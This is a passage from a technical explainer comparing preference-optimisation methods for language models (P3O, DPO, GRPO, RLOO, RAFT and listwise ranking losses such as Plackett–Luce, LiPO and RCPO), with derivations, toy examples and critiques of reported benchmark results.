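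The published examples show that the models' answers were generally poor. When a user asked how to make soap at home, the SFT model produced nonsense about "watering shells and Ocean Aerosols", online DPO produced advice against trying, and PPO produced praise for soap-making as a way to get involved in the community. P3O's answer included oil and lye but also recommended deodorants and freezing the ingredients. GPT-4 rated this answer the most helpful, which it was, but following it would not have produced soap. Results from models this weak may not carry over to better ones.

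The tuning gave P3O no obvious advantage over PPO. Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for PPO and used the best one for P3O and online DPO as well. They also doubled PPO's batch so that every method trained on the same number of responses, which meant that P3O and online DPO trained on half as many prompts as PPO. Using PPO's learning rate is a bigger concern for online DPO. DPO's gradient contains an extra factor $\beta$, so the same learning rate produces steps of a different size, and online DPO might have had a better frontier with a tuned learning rate.

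Among four KL coefficients from 0.02 to 0.2, the larger ones improved P3O's frontier slightly but reduced its final reward more. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small coefficient may be the better choice.

### One direction and several weights

Wu and colleagues suggest that online DPO uses more divergence because it pulls the policy towards a target distribution, and the steps on the way there need not be efficient. To examine such explanations, we can compare the updates directly. For a pair in which $y_1$ has the higher reward, P3O and DPO both move the policy along

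$$w \cdot \big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

and differ only in the weight $w$. Two other methods have the same form.

*Leave-one-out REINFORCE* (RLOO) is a policy gradient method that uses the average reward of the other responses in a group as each response's baseline. With two responses, the advantages are $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$. Averaging over both responses gives a weight of $(r_1 - r_2)/2$, the same weight that P3O without clipping gives to fresh samples. P3O therefore differs from two-sample RLOO in how it treats older samples.

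GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two responses, the standard deviation is half the reward difference, so the response with the higher reward always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, whether the difference is 0.01 or 20. The weight is then 1/2, ignoring clipping and GRPO's division by response length.

For DPO, let $m$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. If the label always favours $y_1$, the weight is $\beta\sigma(-m)$. If the labels are random, as in online DPO, the average weight depends on how often $y_1$ wins. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives this average as the true preference probability minus the probability that the policy implies. If a reward model supplies the labels, the average weight is $\beta[\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \sigma(m)]$.

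P3O's KL penalty makes its weight look surprisingly similar. The penalty subtracts the implicit reward from each reward, so the full weight is $\frac{1}{2}[(r_1 - r_2) - m]$. The table gives the weights in the toy example with $\beta = 1$:

| Method | Weight | C over B at the start | C over A at the start | C over B if C's reward is 20 | C over B at a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O and two-sample RLOO, with KL penalty in the reward | $\frac{1}{2}[(r_1 - r_2) - m]$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.50 | 0 |
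| Online DPO, random labels | $\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \sigma(m)$ | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 |
| DPO, label fixed | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Two-sample GRPO | $\frac{1}{2}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The last column uses C's original reward of 2.) P3O and online DPO both stop pushing when the margin equals the reward difference, so they settle at the same KL-regularised optimum of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. P3O's weight grows with the reward difference without limit, while online DPO's cannot exceed $\beta$, which makes online DPO less sensitive to extreme scores. When C's reward rises to 20, online DPO's average push on B at the start stays positive, at 0.01, whereas P3O's becomes −0.99. The bounded weight also means that online DPO gives relatively more weight to pairs with small differences, which may be one reason for its higher divergence, though the experiments did not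 test this.

Fixed labels have no such resting point. The weight in the third row shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

Two-sample GRPO is also linked to RAFT. In the table's toy example, its average push is −0.25 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.16 for C, the same amounts by which one exact round of best-of-2 changed the three probabilities. They match because the winner and the loser together are two ordinary samples from the policy, and the average gradient of ordinary samples is zero. Raising the winner with a weight of 1 is therefore the same, on average, as raising the winner and lowering the loser with a weight of 1/2 each. On the first step after sampling, RAFT with $K = 2$, two-sample GRPO and DPO with fixed labels on fresh pairs all have the same expected gradient, apart from DPO's factor $\beta$. How they treat the loser affects the noise in that step and everything that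 happens later in the batch.

### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Since late 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether GRPO is a form of DPO. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025; not the P3O team) recasts GRPO as contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing good examples with bad ones, and argues that this reveals a fundamental connection to DPO. This led the team to try GRPO with only two responses per prompt, which others had considered too few. They report that two responses worked as well as sixteen, with an eighth of the samples and over 70% less training time.

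The contrastive form is easiest to see with right-or-wrong rewards. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive it in a few lines from GRPO's advantages for right and wrong answers. If $p$ is the share of right answers in the group, multiplying each advantage by the share of answers that have it gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in both cases, with opposite signs, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar{\rho}^{+} - \bar{\rho}^{-}\big)\Big]$$

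where $\bar{\rho}^{+}$ and $\bar{\rho}^{-}$ are the average clipped probability ratios of the right and the wrong answers. This difference is also an average over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and every pair in a group has the same weight. The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which scales the contribution of the whole group, is largest when half of the answers are right. *SPS* (2026) gives a similar formula with the same square root and attributes it to *It Takes Two*.

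DPO makes the same kind of contrast, but inside a logistic function, so its weight shrinks as the margin grows. GRPO's formula has no such function. Some later accounts omit this difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the loss of two-sample GRPO as approximately equal to DPO's logistic loss, with the policy that generated the samples as the reference model. The approximation is good for the first steps on a batch, when the margin is near zero and the logistic weight is near 1/2. But DPO's fixed reference gives the policy a point at which to stop changing, whereas the reference in the Guide's formula changes with every batch.

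Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, make the narrower claim that DPO and GRPO share the same direction of optimisation for a pair. They infer that DPO can replace GRPO and take less compute when an agent's attempts involve many steps and tool calls. They are right about the direction, but the same is true of any method that makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, including P3O. Such methods can differ only in the weight they give each pair, and those weights determine where training ends.

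Gaikwad (2026) makes the opposing case in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, using a program that reduces preference objectives to a standard form. Of the 33 methods tested, ten, including DPO, have the same form, and GRPO does not. Gaikwad proves that GRPO differs with an example of four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group of only the first two, their GRPO advantages differ by 2, but in the full group of four, they differ by only about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two responses never depends on which other responses are present.

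This argument holds for groups of more than two responses, where the difference depends on the other rewards as well as the number of responses. If the other two rewards were 0.9 and 0.7, the group would still have four members, but the difference would be about 2.5. The argument does not apply when every group has two members, because the difference is then always 2 unless the rewards are equal. Gaikwad also lists RLOO as dependent on the group. In a group of $K$ responses, RLOO's advantages for any two differ by $K/(K-1)$ times the reward difference. That gap depends on the group's size, which developers normally keep fixed, but not on the other responses in it.

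Gaikwad treats two methods as equivalent if they agree on the order of responses and on the best decision. Such methods can still have different gradients and train differently, so we can't predict from either side's conclusion how the methods behave in practice.

In the toy example, if two-sample GRPO has a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ and trains until its average gradient is zero, its final probabilities are about 0.28 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.41 for C. Online DPO and P3O end at 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. If C's reward rises to 20, GRPO's final probabilities stay the same because only the order of the rewards matters, while online DPO and P3O give C almost all the probability. So two-sample GRPO is not equivalent to DPO, although the two agree on the direction of each pair's update and, on fresh samples, on the first step.

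When rewards are only right or wrong, two-sample GRPO is closer to P3O than to DPO. The reward difference between a right and a wrong answer is then always the same, so a method that uses only the sign of that difference loses nothing, and two-sample GRPO, RLOO and unclipped P3O have the same weights up to a constant. One would also expect the good two-response results in *It Takes Two* from P3O's derivation, so they are not specific evidence for a link with DPO.

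Other researchers still treat the two signals as distinct. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) adds a DPO-style term for pairs within each group to the GRPO loss and adjusts its weight during training so that neither term dominates. If GRPO were already DPO, adding this term would do little more than increase the learning rate. *ReNCE* (2026) objects that the contrastive framework in *It Takes Two* does not by itself specify an objective, and calls the evidence for online DPO as an alternative to GRPO inconclusive. Of the two earlier studies it discusses, one reports no complete results on standard mathematics benchmarks, and the other used private training data and reached rather low scores with both methods.

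### Weighting a comparison by its uncertainty

P3O trusts a reward difference of 2 equally whether the reward model is sure of both scores or is guessing. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, give each response an interval of plausible rewards instead of a single number. If $c_i$ is the middle of response $i$'s interval and $h_i$ half its width, the advantage in a group of $K$ responses is

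$$A_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly uncertainty reduces a comparison's influence. When all intervals have zero width, this is the reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With two responses, it is P3O's reward difference, scaled down when either score is uncertain, up to a constant factor.

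With three or more responses, the weights can also change an advantage's sign. In one group from the training logs, seven of eight answers were right. One right answer had a wide interval whose midpoint lay just below the group's average, so ordinary averaging gave it an advantage of −0.002. Range-GRPO corrected the sign, giving it about +0.003, but both values are negligible compared with the −0.68 that ordinary averaging gave the wrong answer.

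Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics prompts with known answers and 1,024 prompts from other subjects without answers, for which a smaller model acted as judge. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6% on other benchmarks, while the best competing method that also used unlabelled prompts averaged 40.6% and 52.9%. That method obtains its training signal in a different way, so the gain could come from the judge and not from the pairwise weights. A smaller test with GPT-2 isolates the effect of the weights better, because all the methods built their intervals in the same way. Range-GRPO reached 39.4% accuracy, against 31.8% using only the midpoints, but the standard deviations over three runs were 7.7 and 14.1 points, so the difference may be noise.

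## Does ranking more than two responses help?

P3O and DPO learn from two responses at a time, but preference data often come in longer lists, as they did for InstructGPT. A reward model can also rank any number of responses. A ranking of five responses contains ten pairs. Developers often train only on the pair made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, which *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) describes as a widely used way to build pairwise datasets.

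In the toy example, this keeps the comparison of C with A and leaves B out. Keeping only the best response, as RAFT does, discards the fact that B is better than A. With five responses, knowing only which one is best determines the order of four of the ten pairs, and knowing the top two in order determines seven.

The pairs that developers discard are also the least reliable. The toy labeller prefers C to A 88% of the time, but it prefers C to B and B to A only 73% of the time each. A full ranking gives more information per prompt, but a larger share of its comparisons are wrong.

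### The Plackett–Luce model

The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response on the list, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. In each choice, a response's chance is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

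With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the toy example, the labeller picks C first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1) \approx 0.665$ and then B over A with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.731$. The order C, B, A therefore has probability 0.486. The next most likely order, B, C, A, has probability 0.216, and the reverse order, A, B, C, has probability 0.024.

Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.471 instead. This treats the comparisons as independent, so it leaves a 12.7% chance that they form a cycle, such as C over B, B over A and A over C, which no ranking can contain. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that training on separate pairs is statistically less efficient because it ignores how the pairs in a ranking depend on each other.

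Plackett–Luce can mispredict rankings when responses are near-copies, as samples from one language model often are. Suppose a list contains B and two almost identical versions of C. A labeller who prefers B to C 27% of the time should put B first in about 27% of rankings, but Plackett–Luce predicts 16% because it treats the two versions of C as separate alternatives.

### Listwise DPO

To turn this model into a training loss, we replace each reward with the policy's implicit reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ cancels within each fraction, as it did for pairs, which gives the listwise DPO loss:

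$$L_{\text{list}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that Rafailov and colleagues mentioned this extension in the DPO paper but did not test it.

The table shows how strongly the first training step pushes each log-probability in the toy example if the observed order is C, B, A. The values are in units of $\beta$, and all implicit rewards are zero at this point.

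| What training uses | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst only | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Best against all the others | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| All three pairs, added up | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Full ranking, listwise DPO | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |

Choosing only the best response treats B and A alike. The full ranking raises B slightly, because B loses one three-way choice but wins a two-way choice, and the two-way win has a larger effect.

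If preferences follow Plackett–Luce and the data are unlimited, listwise DPO and DPO on all pairs reach the same policy, since both recover the true differences in reward. Listwise training can still reduce the number of rankings needed to reach that policy.

### RRHF and Preference Ranking Optimization

Two methods from 2023 trained on lists without a reference model. *RRHF*, by Yuan and colleagues, starts from the average log-probability per token, $p_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)/|y_i|$, which prevents long responses from scoring low merely because they are long. It penalises every pair that the model puts in the wrong order and adds the SFT loss on the best response:

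$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}|x)$$

If we treat the toy responses as single tokens, all three pairs start in the wrong order and the penalties add up to 1.83. The penalties disappear as soon as C is more likely than B and B is more likely than A, even if the probabilities are as close as 0.34, 0.331 and 0.329. After that, only the SFT term has an effect.

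Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, replaced the penalties with successive contrasts. Their method, PRO, contrasts the best response with all the others, drops it, contrasts the second with those that remain, and so on. The result is the Plackett–Luce loss applied to $p_i$ instead of the implicit reward, again with SFT on the best response:

$$L_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} e^{p_i}} + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}}$$

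An optional refinement penalises much worse responses more heavily than slightly worse ones. It changed the average reward by less than half a point, as long as SFT was also used.

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the human-labelled pairs in HH-RLHF. They then added a third response to each pair, either from Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, or from ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the three responses, and a different one scored the results from 0 to 100.

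| Training data | SFT on the best | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.83 | 52.75 | 52.25 | 55.35 |
| Lists of three with Alpaca | 57.66 | 59.27 | 55.39 | 58.72 |
| Lists of three with ChatGPT | 63.83 | 64.10 | 63.12 | 67.97 |

Every method improved with longer lists, mostly because the lists contained better text to imitate. SFT on the best response ignores the rest of the ranking, yet it gained 15 points from the ChatGPT responses, more than PRO's 12.6. PRO beat DPO by 2.6 points on pairs but fell slightly behind it on the Alpaca lists, so its lead did not come from ranking more than two responses.

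An ablation measures the value of the lower ranks more directly. When Song and colleagues kept only the first contrast, between the best response and the other two, PRO's reward fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the Alpaca lists and from 67.97 to 67.75 on the ChatGPT lists. Ranking the other two responses against each other therefore added about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Rewards generally rose as the lists grew to five responses, though a second or third response from Alpaca added little, while further responses from ChatGPT kept helping. Variety also mattered. In lists of four, including one response from Alpaca and one from a weaker model, Curie, worked better than including two from Alpaca. But the SFT weight $\alpha$ was $0.05(K-1)^2$, which rises from 0.05 for pairs to 0.8 for lists of five, so longer lists also changed the balance between ranking and imitation. The human evaluation covered only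 the model trained on pairs.

### LiPO weights the pairs

Ranking many items is an old problem in search engines, which order documents by relevance. Liu, Qin and colleagues (not the Liu and colleagues who tested SPIN) borrow a loss from that field. Their method, LiPO-λ, trains on all pairs with DPO's logistic loss but gives each pair its own weight:

$$L_{\text{LiPO-}\lambda} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log\big(1 + e^{-(\hat{r}_i - \hat{r}_j)}\big)\right], \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

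Here $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is the response's current position when the policy sorts the list by implicit reward. The weight is how much *discounted cumulative gain*, a standard ranking metric, would change if the two responses swapped places. The top positions affect this metric most, so errors there have the largest weights.

A reward model compares the responses in pairs, and each response's label is the average of its results. In the toy example, the labels are 0.70 for C, 0.50 for B and 0.30 for A. Suppose the policy currently ranks A first and C last. With base-2 logarithms, the weights are 0.20 for the pair C and A, 0.07 for B and A, and 0.03 for C and B. Ordinary DPO on all pairs would weight the three equally.

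Using the labels also separates clear rankings from doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of one list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and another labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett–Luce treats them identically. If the policy ranks both lists the same way, LiPO-λ gives the pair of top and bottom responses about 50 times less weight in the second list. The LiPO-λ loss is a sum over pairs, but each weight depends on positions in the whole list, so the method is not clearly pair-wise or list-wise in the sense Gao and colleagues use.

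The experiments used a 770-million-parameter policy, which wrote eight responses per prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model. Pairwise DPO, listwise DPO and LiPO-λ all did better with lists than with pairs, but only LiPO-λ kept improving with every increase in list length. Liu and colleagues report that it outperformed both versions of DPO by a clear margin on summarisation and dialogue tasks. Because pairwise DPO also improved, some of the benefit of a list is available without a new loss.

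### RCPO replaces the preference model

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) generalises listwise DPO into a framework called *ranked choice preference optimisation* (RCPO). The loss can be derived from any model of how people choose from a list, provided the model depends only on the rewards and is tractable to fit. The data can be a full ranking, the best $k$ responses in order, or only the best response.

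Besides Plackett–Luce, they try a *Mallows-type* model, which ignores the size of reward differences. If $d(y)$ responses on the list are better than $y$, the labeller picks $y$ as the best with probability

$$P(y) = \frac{\phi^{d(y)}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}}$$

where $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\phi = 0.5$, the toy probabilities are 0.57 for C, 0.29 for B and 0.14 for A, and they would stay the same if C's reward were 20. Tang and Feng estimate $\phi$ for each prompt from the entropy of the model's output and give more weight to prompts on which preferences seem consistent.

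Fitting this model means minimizing the number of pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. A count has no useful gradient, so the method smooths it with the logistic function. A pair with margin $m$ then gets a gradient weight proportional to $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is largest at $m = 0$, where the policy favors neither response. At a margin of −4, where the policy strongly favors the response labeled worse, this factor is 0.02, while DPO's corresponding weight is 0.98. The loss therefore mostly ignores labels that the policy strongly contradicts, including some that are correct.

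The losses were tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using up to five responses per prompt, ranked by a reward model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a GPT model prefers the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4. The first column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Loss and data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
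| Before training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO, one pair | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top-2 ranking | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, best of the list | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top 2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, one pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, best of the list | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, top 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

The best variant beats DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but using the Mallows loss on ordinary pairs accounts for 8.5 of those points. On Arena-Hard, that loss accounts for 3.9 of the 4.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from changing the pairwise loss rather than from ranking more responses. After accounting for length, the best variant leads DPO by only 0.7 points.

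Within the DPO family, training on a list of responses instead of a pair raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval score by almost 8 points, but the corrected score by at most 0.1. Ranking the top two responses instead of only choosing the best did not help the DPO family, although it did help with the Mallows loss. RRHF scored 25.4 on uncorrected AlpacaEval, barely better than the untrained model, but the paper lists the same two AlpacaEval scores for another hinge method, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

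DPO on all pairs did worse than DPO on a single pair, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. One possible cause is overfitting on overlapping comparisons, as happened with InstructGPT's reward model.

Results on other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO led the top-2 Mallows variant by 2.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the Mallows variant led by 6.3 points, but the two tied on Arena-Hard.

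### Errors near the top and in the middle

With lists of five responses, Tang and Feng's uncorrected AlpacaEval score rose from 51.2 when only the best response was identified to 53.0 when the top two were ranked, then fell to 52.6 for the top three and 51.1 for the full order. These differences are close to the margin of error, but they suggest that the lower ranks added little. Tang and Feng argue that this is because responses below the top are harder to tell apart, so asking labellers to order them adds noise and makes their task harder.

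Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), who are not the P3O team, measured the effect of wrong rankings directly in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. They trained on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses and corrupted the training rankings either by swapping the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, on correctly ranked test lists.

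| Training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B: DPO | Listwise | Robust | Qwen3-8B: DPO | Listwise | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Close pair swapped in every list | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top in every list | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

On clean data, listwise DPO raised the share of pairs the larger model ordered correctly from 66% to 68%, but it did not help the smaller model. Swapping close neighbours in the ranking did little damage, even when it affected every list. Ranking the wrong response first did far more, because the first choice in Plackett–Luce involves the whole list. Noise between similar responses in the middle therefore does little harm, but it is one reason the middle adds so little.

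The robust loss guards against wrong rankings by mixing in the worst possible one:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\eta)\, L_{\text{list}}(\text{observed order}) + \eta\, \max_{\text{orders}} L_{\text{list}}$$

The paper writes the weight $\eta$ as $\rho$, and the table uses 0.05. A list of ten has over 3.6 million possible orders, but the worst one is always the reverse of the policy's current ranking, so finding it only requires sorting the list. With two responses and $\eta = 0.1$, a single label no longer pushes the margin towards infinity, because the loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference is 90%, a margin of about 2.2. However, too large an $\eta$ does harm. On Qwen3-8B, raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the score in every row of the table, to 0.076 in the last one.

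Wu, Qian and colleagues also ran the method online, using a reward model to rank newly generated responses. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses. The last two rows use the best $\eta$ for each model, 0.02 and 0.05.

| Responses per prompt | Robust term | Win rate, Qwen3-0.6B | Win rate, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | No | 5.9% | 23.8% |
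| 2 | Yes | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| 4 | Yes | 10.5% | 28.9% |

Ranking four responses worked slightly worse than ranking two without the robust term, but 0.3 and 1.2 points better with it. These results fit Wu, Qian and colleagues' conclusion that robustness makes longer lists more reliable, but adding the robust term to pairs improved the results more than using longer lists did.

### Ranked f-divergence alignment

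Haldar and colleagues' method, f-RPO, sorts responses into two overlapping pools, preferred and less-preferred, instead of modelling a labeller's choices. A response's rank determines how much it contributes to each pool. In a list of three, C makes up two thirds of the preferred pool and B one third, while A makes up seven ninths of the less-preferred pool and B two ninths. Training then estimates how far apart the pools are using an *f-divergence*, one of a family of measures that includes the KL divergence.

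With the total-variation version of this measure, the loss for one list of three is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\tfrac{2}{3}\,\sigma(\hat{r}_C) - \tfrac{1}{9}\,\sigma(\hat{r}_B) + \tfrac{7}{9}\,\sigma(\hat{r}_A)\right]$$

This loss, like SPACE's, has a separate term for each response. Haldar and colleagues prove that at the optimum the implicit rewards never reverse the true order of the responses. The policy's probabilities follow the same order if $\beta$ is small enough for the implicit rewards to outweigh differences in the reference model's probabilities.

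Each training list contained five responses, one from each of five models. After an equal number of training steps, the methods were compared by the Spearman correlation between the policy's ranking and a reward model's. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 with pairwise DPO, 0.113 with listwise DPO, and 0.149 and 0.165 with two versions of f-RPO. On the other two models, listwise DPO's gain over pairwise DPO was only 0.005.

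The larger gain from f-RPO could come from the divergence rather than from ranking more than two responses, since the comparison has no f-divergence method trained on pairs. A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B does support ranking more responses, because the total-variation version of f-RPO and listwise DPO both improved as the number of ranked responses grew.

A model that ranks existing responses better does not necessarily write better ones. When GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model's answers with those of its base model, the total-variation version of f-RPO won between 55% and 95% of the time across four models. Listwise DPO won between 49% and 69%, so on one model it did no better than the base model. The test did not include pairwise DPO. Haldar and colleagues also trained only on rankings whose neighbouring scores were clearly separated. This favours lists, because it removes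 much of the noise that makes the middle ranks hard to use.

### Who supplies the ranking, and at what cost?

The original argument for ranking lists of responses was that it saves human labour. A labeller who ranks four responses reads one prompt and four responses and produces six comparisons, whereas six separate pairs would require reading six prompts and twelve responses. However, the six comparisons from one ranking all concern the same prompt, and they contain less information than six separate pairs, since four responses have 24 possible orders while six separate pairs have 64 possible outcomes.

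This argument mostly doesn't apply to the experiments, where a reward model or GPT-4 usually did the ranking. When a reward model trained on human pairs ranks eight responses instead of two, it adds no new human judgements. Longer lists can still help the policy learn more from the reward model, but they also pass on the reward model's errors. Liu and colleagues report that LiPO-λ also worked best on OpenAssistant, a dataset with human rankings. That is better evidence for human lists than any result from a reward model.

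The comparisons also tend to give longer lists more resources. Tang and Feng's training time rose from 2.3 hours with pairs to 3.5 hours with lists of five, and generating and scoring the extra responses takes additional work. Haldar and colleagues matched the number of training steps, but if batches have the same number of examples in both cases, a step on lists of five processes 2.5 times as many responses as a step on pairs.

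A fairer test would fix the total number of responses, for example by comparing 10,000 prompts with four responses each against 20,000 prompts with two. The pairs would cover twice as many prompts, but human labellers would have 10,000 more prompts to read. If a reward model ranked the responses instead, using lists of four would save very little.

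## How do RAFT, SPIN and P3O compare with DPO?

The methods differ in what they require before training and in the resources they use during it. Online and offline DPO use the same loss, but they differ enough in both respects to have separate columns.

| | RAFT | SPIN | P3O | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Prompts and a reward model | Prompts with one good response each | Prompts and a reward model | Labelled pairs | Prompts and a reward model or labeller |
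| Who writes the responses | Current model | Dataset (chosen) and current model (rejected) | Current model | Any model or person | Current model |
| Who ranks them | Reward model | Nobody; SPIN assumes the ranking | Reward model | People or another model, in advance | Reward model or labeller, during training |
| Pushes worse responses down | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward changes that leave the update the same | Any that keep the same response on top | Uses no reward | Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt | Uses only labels | Any that keep the order, if the better response always gets the label |
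| Models in memory | One at a time | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Responses to sample | K per prompt in each round | 1 per prompt in each round | 2 per prompt throughout | None | 2 or more per prompt throughout |

The memory row counts the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Offline DPO can also run with only the policy in memory, because its dataset never changes and the reference model's probabilities can be computed once and saved.

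### Why the original papers give no overall ranking

The original results should not be combined into a single ranking, because each paper used a different baseline. Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO, not DPO. The SPIN paper used an offline DPO model trained on another dataset, and the P3O paper used an online version of DPO that got its labels from a reward model.

The base models, prompts and judges also differed, and these can matter more than the method. In *Back to Basics* (2024), a study from the company Cohere, GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers over those in the dataset 39.0% of the time when the base model was Pythia-6.9B and 61.9% when it was Llama-7B, with the same prompts and judge. RAFT and DPO were never more than 4 points apart on either model.

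### RAFT against DPO on the same data

That study is also the best direct comparison of RAFT with DPO. The researchers used two datasets that the P3O team had also used, the TL;DR summaries and the HH conversations. For each setting, they fine-tuned a model, trained a reward model on the human preference pairs, and started every method from the same checkpoint. GPT-4 then compared the answers to 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries or the dataset's preferred responses. The table gives win rates in per cent.

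| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Average length in tokens (HH, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

With four samples per prompt, RAFT beat DPO in all three settings, but with two it won only on the summaries. On 1,000 prompts, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 3 or 4 points, so only the leads on summaries are clear. In the Llama setting, DPO's answers were also two thirds longer than those of RAFT with $K = 4$. That may have flattered its score with GPT-4 as the judge. (PPO's answers of 16 tokens suggest that its run went wrong, so its row probably says little about PPO.)

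RAFT had a reward model and fresh samples throughout training, while DPO had only the fixed pairs. When DPO also gets fresh samples, it usually outperforms RAFT. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which shares authors with the RAFT paper, tested this on the Zephyr SFT model with prompts from UltraFeedback. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences for three rounds of DPO. By the second round, the trained model scored higher than both RAFT and Zephyr's offline DPO model on AlpacaEval 2. After the third, its length-controlled win rate against a version of GPT-4 was 24.17%.

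The evidence from mathematics conflicts. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that iterative DPO, adapted to solutions that take several turns, beat RAFT on all four base models. The paper attributes the advantage to iterative DPO's use of incorrect solutions, which RAFT discards. But in the later experiment by Xiong and colleagues, iterative DPO scored below plain RAFT.

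The same paper on maths agents also measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in $n$ attempts. Preference learning improved this only for small $n$. With more than 16 attempts, all the models did about equally well, including those without preference training. So on these benchmarks, the methods differ mainly in how reliably they get the model to produce solutions it could already find.

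### SPIN and P3O have had fewer tests

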